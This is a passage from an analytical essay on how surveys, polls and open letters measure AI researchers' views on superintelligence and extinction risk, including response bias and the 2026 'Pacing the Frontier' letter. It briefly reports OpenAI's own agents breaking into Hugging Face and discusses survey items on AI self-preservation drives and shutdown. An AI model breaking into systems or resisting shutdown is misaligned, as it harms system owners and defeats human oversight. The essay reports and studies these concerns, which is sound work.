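The London survey is evidence against the idea that many researchers hold the strong form of the priority claim, though it does not refute the danger claim or the modest priority claim. Someone who thought superintelligence was one of the most important problems in the world would very likely mention it when asked about their greatest worry about AI, and at most about one researcher in ten did. That is close to the 13% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who put Russell's problem among the most important in the field. The two surveys had different samples and methods, so their rough agreement makes the result somewhat more credible.

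Some researchers in the survey also reject the fear outright. More answers mentioned hype than existential risk. One respondent, whose answer Karanam used to illustrate malicious use, wrote that a superintelligent AI that had "gone rogue" didn't worry them, but people who deploy much stupider AI for their own benefit did. Nobody knows how many others would have said the same, because respondents were not asked what doesn't worry them.

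An open question measures what comes to mind, which depends partly on what people have just been reading or working on. A list of options reminds them of possibilities they might not have mentioned. After the 2008 American election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most. Given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when there was no list. A conversation about a particular danger can prompt people even more strongly. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about AI that automates AI research. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

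### The AAAI survey of 2025

Nine years after Etzioni's poll, the AAAI published a much broader study of the field's future. Its panel surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them from universities. The result that drew the most attention was that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This answer is easy to misread in the way Etzioni misread his own poll. Respondents were judging one route to AGI rather than how dangerous AGI would be, and someone who doubted that route could still expect somebody to find a better one soon. The answer is some evidence that many of them saw superintelligence as distant, but they gave it before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

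The panel's other questions on AGI were closer to policy. About 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed a proposal to halt AGI research until such systems could be fully controlled. Many people who fear AGI could also oppose that halt, because full control is a very demanding standard and research might be the only way to reach it.

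The panel survey had no question about how likely a catastrophe was, and its respondents chose to take part. It is useful mainly as evidence that people who support safety do not necessarily support stopping.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

In the most recent poll, which is also one of the smallest, Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to papers on AI, counting unreviewed preprints. Playtech.ro reports that 37.9% named human misuse as the greatest risk of the next ten years, 28.2% chose structural effects, such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misalignment.

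That last figure is six times the London survey's 3.4% for existential risk, but the comparison is misleading. Misalignment is a broader category, and Cybernews listed it as a possible answer. The London survey also came before the incidents of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, and the polls don't separate their effects.

On policy, 39.2% of Cybernews's respondents wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups add up to 54.9%, and Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Even if Cybernews had picked its 103 respondents at random from the whole field, the margin of error would have been about 10 percentage points,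 so the poll can't establish that a majority of researchers agree.

Another reason for caution is that about 22% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and 5.9%, or six people, thought superintelligence did. They may have read the definitions loosely, or they may be unusual in other ways. Respondents overall were also less gloomy than the headlines suggest, since 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

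AI Impacts asked larger samples what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and their answers were more evenly divided. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 34.7% of 675 respondents chose a slower rate and 38.4% a faster one. By December 2024 the two sides were equal at 34%, and the share who wanted much slower progress had risen from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have moved further towards caution since then, but the Cybernews poll is only weak evidence of that because it asked a different question of a much smaller group.

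### The wordings side by side

Few of these questions mention superintelligence, so the third column gives the claim that each one comes closest to testing.

| Survey | What researchers had to judge | Closest claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | When superintelligence will arrive | Possibility | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
| Language-processing researchers, 2022 | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | Danger | 36% agreed |
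| AI Impacts, 2023 | Whether Russell's argument points at an important problem | Priority, in its strong form for the top answer | 54% at least "very important", including 13% "among the most important" |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | How valuable it is to work on that problem today | Priority | Not generally more valuable than other problems in AI |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | How much society should prioritize AI safety research | Priority, for AI risks of every kind | 72% more or much more |
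| AI Impacts, 2024 | How much concern two scenarios of AI with the wrong goals deserve | Danger and priority together | 46% and 43% substantial or extreme |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Which speed of progress would make them most optimistic | Policy | 34% faster, 29% current, 34% slower |
| University College London | What worries them most about AI | Priority, in its strong form | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
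| AAAI, 2025 | Whether scaling up current methods will produce AGI | Possibility, by one route | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| AAAI, 2025 | Whether to halt AGI research until full control is possible | Policy | 70% opposed |
| Cybernews, 2026 | The greatest risk from AI in the next ten years | Priority, in its strong form | 20.4% misalignment |
| Cybernews, 2026 | The right pace for the most advanced AI | Policy | 39.2% slower, 15.7% pause, 25.5% current |

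## How much does the answer depend on who is asked?

Researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. People at a lecture on the subject at Harvard in March 2026 answered almost the same question, and their median was around 50%. A small difference in wording may explain part of that gap, but most of it probably comes from who was answering.

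### Who counts as an expert?

Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so nobody is an expert on one in the way a cardiologist is an expert on hearts. Some people know how to build AI, some have studied how it might cause a catastrophe, and some are good at forecasting events of many kinds, but few people combine all three.

Training neural networks teaches people how the systems learn and where they fail, but little about whether companies would notice a problem or governments would act. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that its respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting. People who study AI risk have thought harder about companies and governments, but few would have entered the field if they had considered the risk negligible. Superforecasters have a verifiable record, but it covers short-range questions, and most of them know less about AI than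 the people who build it.

The answer varies with who is asked, even when the question stays the same. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. A pollster can't avoid choosing between groups by surveying them all together, because the combined median depends on how many people come from each group.

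### A summit, a lecture and a newspaper poll

Three polls from 2026 reached very different groups. The table sets them beside AI Impacts' any-cause question from 2023.

| Who answered | What they judged | Period | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences, 2023 | AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 1,321 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 59 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
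| Audience of a Harvard lecture, March 2026, before the talk | The same as the conference authors, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | No limit | 89 | Median between 40% and 60%, mean about 50% |
| Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | Advanced AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control | Before 2050 | 50 | From low to 80%, with some refusing to estimate |

The summit brought together leaders of organisations that work on AI safety and other existential risks. Its organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who gave permission. The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, though AI probably accounts for most of it. Individual answers ran from 5% to 95%, partly because people defined the terms differently. One attendee put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and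 added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Most of these people had decided that the risk was serious before they took up their work, so their median is weak evidence of how worried anyone else should be, though it is good evidence of how worried the most committed people are.

Even this group did not clearly want more work on the superintelligence problem. Organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort put into the danger that a group of humans would use AI to seize power permanently. The group leaned very slightly towards putting less into the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. They were judging changes from present spending, so an attendee could consider misalignment the greatest danger and still think it already got a fair share of the community's money.

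The Harvard audience came to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended and that 89 answered both before and after. Only ten of the 89 said they had expert knowledge of the subject. Kestin and Soares took their question from AI Impacts but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption can raise an answer a great deal. Someone who puts the risk at 50% if nobody intervenes and 10% if governments do, and considers the two equally likely, would answer 50% at Harvard and 30% to AI Impacts.

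For a cleaner comparison, several pollsters used identical words to ask whether people agreed with a sentence from a 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. Earlier, 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed in a July 2023 poll, as had about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Growing alarm over time can't explain this pattern, because the students answered after the voters and agreed much less.

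Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, polled the Nordic group. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, putting the risk at 60–80%. Others said the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said too little is known to make an estimate.

Omni gives no average for the 50. The three mathematicians alone would raise the mean by about four percentage points, and it is unclear how to count the people who refused. Leaving them out assumes they would have answered like everyone else, but refusing may have been their considered view of the evidence.

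The deadlines differ too. If the danger were the same every year, a 25% chance of catastrophe before 2100 would mean only about a 9% chance before 2050. But the summit's attendees probably expect most of the danger well before 2050, since their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033.

### Tool or agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, studied why these estimates differ so much. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. He also invited doctoral students, some of his professional contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

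Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. This definition is closer to superintelligence than most definitions of AGI are. The table gives eight of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the mean rating in each group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
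|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
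| Sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Every mean in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered.

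Field found that respondents who expected AIs to be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that someone can always switch a bad system off. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents who expected self-preservation drives were more likely to think researchers should be concerned, and they wanted more caution. Field describes these as two distinct world views, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

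These beliefs tend to go together, which suggests that people who disagree about the danger often disagree first about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be. But this doesn't show that researchers fall into two camps. Taller people tend to be heavier, yet most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. The average ratings for the tool statements were close to 3, the middle of the scale, so many respondents may have held a mixture of both outlooks or no firm view.

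The 77% agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is one of the highest levels in any survey of AI researchers. The safety researchers raised it only slightly, since leaving out seven people who all agreed would lower it to about 75%. But the statement is easy to agree with, because a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction and people can be concerned without doing anything about it.

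Respondents' other answers show how weak this agreement can be. Of those surveyed, 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must think both. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of these people may have been thinking of the dangers of present systems. The 77%, like the wide support for more safety research, is mainly evidence of concern about AI risks in general.

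### Knowledge and concern

Field also tested how familiar respondents were with four ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of machines with different goals to seek survival and resources. Field overstates this result in the abstract by writing that only 21% had heard of the idea, when 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

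People who knew these ideas were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The link is weaker than that suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion, and some of that may come from the few safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs. Researchers can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. Half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives, although most barely knew the term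 "instrumental convergence".

AI Impacts found a similar link in its much larger survey. On its direct questions about extinction, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports a much wider gap on the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence, which 71% of those who had thought a lot put above 10%, against 34% of those who had thought little. This looks like an error, because another table in the paper gives both groups a median of 5% on that question, and if 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

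Such a link could arise because the arguments are good and worry the people who study them. It could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to study the arguments, as AI Impacts itself points out.

An experiment could separate the two, and Field ran a small one. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted to the different texts in much the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that only unfamiliarity keeps sceptics from worrying, but it isn't strong. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and reading one passage for a few minutes is very different from studying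 the subject for months.

The Harvard lecture had a larger effect. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments beforehand, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. An hour of argument can therefore make newcomers more worried, but they may have been responding to a persuasive speaker, and no comparison group heard a sceptic. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how familiar people were with the subject and how worried they were before the talk, though everyone there had been interested enough to come.

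Sceptics can also turn Field's argument around and say that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work, since his most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. Neither argument is convincing by itself. Astrologers know far more astrological terms than astronomers do, but that doesn't make astrology true. Worried people wrote most of the literature on AI safety, and knowing its vocabulary shows that a person has encountered their arguments but doesn't show that the arguments are right.

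### Laboratories and universities

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues looked for disagreement among researchers by interviewing 25 of the 182 they had invited. Seven of the 25 had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight came through conference workshops, and ten through personal networks and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and nine were academics.

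Of the 25 researchers, 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but their reasons were broader than the superintelligence problem. In 18 interviews, researchers said that automation would amplify any other dangers. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

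The two largest groups differed over how likely an explosion in AI abilities was. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw large obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Everyone from the companies said they discussed the subject regularly at work, but one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

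Interviewees gave several reasons for the split. Company researchers said they had watched objections fail one after another as their models improved. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, partly because AI has so often fallen short of what was promised, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Financial incentives could push company researchers the other way, because their employers depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Strong believers in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for an AI company, so company researchers may have held these views before they joined.

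The views of the companies' researchers deserve extra weight if they come mainly from proximity to the best models, but less if they come mainly from selection or money. The interviews can't settle which explanation is right. Field and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random, used an AI model to help classify their positions, and make no claim about a consensus.

AI Impacts found no such divide in its 2023 survey, where researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5% on the direct extinction questions. Field's 2025 survey found that industry researchers were, if anything, slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. This is most likely because "industry" includes thousands of people who build recommendation systems or software for banks. Frontier companies employ only a small share of AI researchers, so a survey can miss the views of their staff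 even if it represents industry well.

### The people who did not answer

Every survey in this field has far more silent invitees than respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts sent invitations to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, or 15%. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The share of everyone invited who holds that view is

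*rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*,

where *r* is the response rate, *p* is the share of respondents who hold the view and *q* is the share of non-respondents who hold it. Respondents contribute 0.15 × 38% = 5.7%. Nobody knows *q*, so without further assumptions it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| Non-respondents who hold the view | Everyone invited who holds it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% |
| 19%, half as many as among respondents | 22% |
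| 38%, the same as among respondents | 38% |
| 57%, half as many again | 54% |
| 100% | 90.7% |

The range from 5.7% to 90.7% is 85 percentage points wide because 85% of the people invited did not answer. Inviting ten times as many researchers would leave it just as wide if the response rate stayed the same. For Field's 77%, with a response rate of about 10%, the range runs from 7.7% to 97.7%.

The ends of these ranges are not credible. The true figure could be 5.7% only if all 15,681 people who did not reply to AI Impacts rejected a view that more than a third of respondents held. The middle rows are realistic, though, and they run from about a fifth of researchers to more than half. A low response rate is normal for this kind of survey, but it can still leave room for bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis that predicts a rate of about 10% for invitation lists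 of this size.

### What AI Impacts could check

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier trial, many more people replied when they were paid. Payment probably attracts people with all sorts of views, whereas an unpaid survey depends more on those who care about the subject. But the emails linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so anyone curious could find out what it was about.

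The team also used public records to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invitees overall.

These gaps matter only if the missing groups think differently, and mostly they don't seem to. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The shortage of senior authors is therefore unlikely to explain why the survey found so much concern.

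The survey may also have attracted people with a special interest in AI risk, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the 38% who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, removing them would still leave 31% of the remaining respondents with that view.

People who dislike the questions might also open the survey and leave without answering, as Thomas Dietterich's refusal suggests. In 2023, 492 people opened it and answered no questions. If all of them considered the risk negligible, including them would lower the 38% to about 32%. Few people dropped out once they had started, and respondents answered, on average, 96% of the opinion questions they saw.

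None of these checks can establish whether the people who never opened the survey hold different views from those who replied, because AI Impacts doesn't know what they think. Two researchers of the same age, with the same job and number of citations, can hold opposite views about superintelligence. One may delete the email because he considers the subject silly, yet his public record would look just like that of the colleague who replied. A worried researcher at a frontier company may also fail to respond because he has no time for surveys.

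AI Impacts could learn more by picking a few hundred non-respondents at random, phoning them and offering larger payments. If 60% of them answered, the range of 85 percentage points would shrink to about 34, before allowing for sampling error.

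## What do open letters and international reports show?

An open letter has no response rate. Its organisers know how many people signed, but they rarely know how many others read it and refused, never heard of it, or meant to sign and forgot. If 1,000 AI researchers sign a letter about superintelligence, at least 1,000 were willing to endorse it in public, but that minimum would be the same whether the organisers had approached 1,100 researchers or 100,000.

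Surveys also count the people who disagree, which letters can't do because people may have other reasons for not signing. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. He still worked at Google, and he later told the *New York Times* that he hadn't wanted to criticise the company publicly before he left. By the end of May he had left and had signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

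Signatures have one advantage over anonymous survey answers, because signatories put their reputations at risk. Letters are therefore better evidence of how firmly the signatories hold a view than of how many people share it.

### A letter almost anyone could sign

In 2009 an AAAI panel of AI researchers met to discuss the long-term future of their field. Most were sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. But they thought more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile.

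Six years later the panel's two chairs, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, signed an open letter that cited the panel as one of its motivations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, hosted the letter. It had over 70 signatories when it appeared in January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists 11,251 signatories.

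*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), an open letter published in *AI Magazine*, describes a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. Its signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", said that AI systems must do what people want them to, and called for help from economics, law and philosophy. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

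The letter's mild wording attracted people who agreed on little else. Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro signed, and so did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who soon argued against them in public. Thomas Dietterich, who later refused to answer AI Impacts' questions, also signed. Other signatories include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the philosopher Huw Price, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatures are good evidence of wide support for a modest claim about priorities for AI in general, but not that the signatories feared superintelligence.

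### Why people signed the call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was much more demanding. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

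Even the number of signatures is uncertain. The institute's page lists 31,810, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months. The difference may be names that were removed because nobody could verify them. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that people had maliciously added others' names before the launch, and said it had since improved its checks.

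The institute also conceded that not all signatories agreed with it completely. For a course project, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories and found out how far some of them disagreed. Thirty-seven contributed and 21 gave interviews.

Almost none of the 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

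The interviewees signed because they thought companies were developing AI too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators. In 2014 he had worried that fear of superintelligence drew attention away from better-understood threats. Interviewees mentioned misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, job losses and the concentration of power. Some did fear extinction, including James Koppel, who argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems.

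The study is small and not peer-reviewed, and the 26% of signatories who replied to the email may differ from those who didn't. But a few clear cases are enough to show that people can sign a long letter while disagreeing with much of it. Vardi, for example, signed but rejected most of what the letter said. The number of signatories is therefore a lower bound on how many people thought the letter worth supporting on balance, but not on how many agreed with any particular sentence.

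### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, avoided most of this problem by asking people to endorse a single sentence. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers said that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that they hoped to make this easier.

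The sentence is close to the strong form of the priority claim. It contains no probability, date or remedy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it. It also covers extinction through misuse of AI, not only through loss of control.

Fortune (2023) reported over 300 signatories at launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, along with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of training machines by reward, signed both this statement and the call for a pause. Philosophers, economists, physicists, lawyers and political scientists also signed, as did specialists in pandemics, nuclear technology and the climate. The press release doesn't break down signatories by profession,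 so it doesn't show whether the economists who signed were typical of economists.

The center claimed that its coalition was "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Signatures can't establish that, but these made it hard to dismiss the worry as a fringe view. Some critics suspect that company leaders describe their products as dangerous to make them sound powerful. This might explain a chief executive's signature, but it doesn't explain Hinton's well, since he had just quit his job at Google.

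In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised an opposing letter. More than 1,300 people signed it, saying that AI was not an existential threat to humanity and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about it. They also asked for professional standards and properly funded regulation.

The sceptical BCS letter drew about four times as many signatures as the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. But BCS could appeal to tens of thousands of members, many of whom work in computing without doing AI research, while the Center for AI Safety sought out eminent people. The difference in totals reflects how the organisers recruited more than the balance of expert opinion. The BCS letter does show that many professionals were willing to reject the danger claim in public, which the extinction statement could not show.

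### A prohibition until scientists agree

The Future of Life Institute made a far stronger demand on 22 October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Anyone could sign, and the statement gained more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 within weeks, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. It now has 134,015.

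Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did several Nobel laureates and some researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Other signatories include Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute's list of notable signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

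Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add very little to economic growth in the next few years, but he can doubt that superintelligence is near and still, without contradiction, want nobody to build it before it is safe.

The condition about consensus puts the burden of proof on developers. Suppose 70% of scientists believed that people could build superintelligence safely and 30% did not. Few would call that a broad consensus, so the prohibition would stay in force even though most experts thought it unnecessary. Someone can support such a rule without expecting a catastrophe if they think the scientists who do expect one should be able to delay the project. The signatures are therefore good evidence of support for the policy, but weaker evidence of how likely the signatories think a disaster is.

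The signatories may not all have had the same policy in mind, because definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A machine that was slightly better than everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would fit Hardin's definition but not Bloomberg Law's.

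Hardin also quotes two prominent supporters who read the same sentence differently. Russell said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence and that 95% of Americans don't want a race to build it. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who, in the institute's own poll, supported the current unregulated development. In the same poll, 64% supported waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe.

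### The companies' own employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatures therefore show what people would endorse at a moment of alarm.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter. Its signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't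 want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Unusually, there is a rough count of the people who could have signed. Thezvi quotes figures that Andrew Trask compiled on the evening of the launch, using LinkedIn to estimate each company's headcount.

| Company | Employees, to the nearest hundred | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
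| Anthropic | 5,600 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,500 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,200 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,300 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably a little too high, because some of the 199 work in other parts of Google. Not all the signatories were researchers. A copy of the list made on launch day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

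Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "strong consensus on this point" among rival companies. The table doesn't show whether that is true of employees as a whole, since many of the other 96% had probably not yet seen the statement. By 2 August the total had grown to 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Johnston's description fits senior staff better. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anca Dragan, the roboticist who now leads safety work at Google DeepMind, and Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, also signed. Both are familiar from the earlier debate. Thezvi suspects that the organisers concentrated on well-known people.

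OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so employees of either company could sign without defying their employer, and some may have signed to please it. Yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list are anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter still saw some risk in being identified.

Seventy of the signatories left comments, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much they disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to slow it to a panicked one.

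The think tank IFP separates the statement into three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and preparing a way to slow it is a good response. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but thought researchers understood much less about how much AI progress would then speed up and what risks would follow. Sawyer's comment shows that someone can sign despite serious doubts about the proposed response, and other signatories may doubt one of the other claims.

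This vagueness was probably deliberate. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean today's security failures or the end of humanity. Thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but approves of it, because a more explicit text would have had fewer signatories. The ambiguity is sensible politics, but it makes a signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes.

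Some signatories cared more about changing opinion than measuring it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher who privately wants to slow down has little reason to say so while he thinks he is alone, but he can see from a list of a thousand colleagues that others agree with him.

### Who signs as the demand grows

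| Text | What it asks for | Closest claim | Signatures | Company leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
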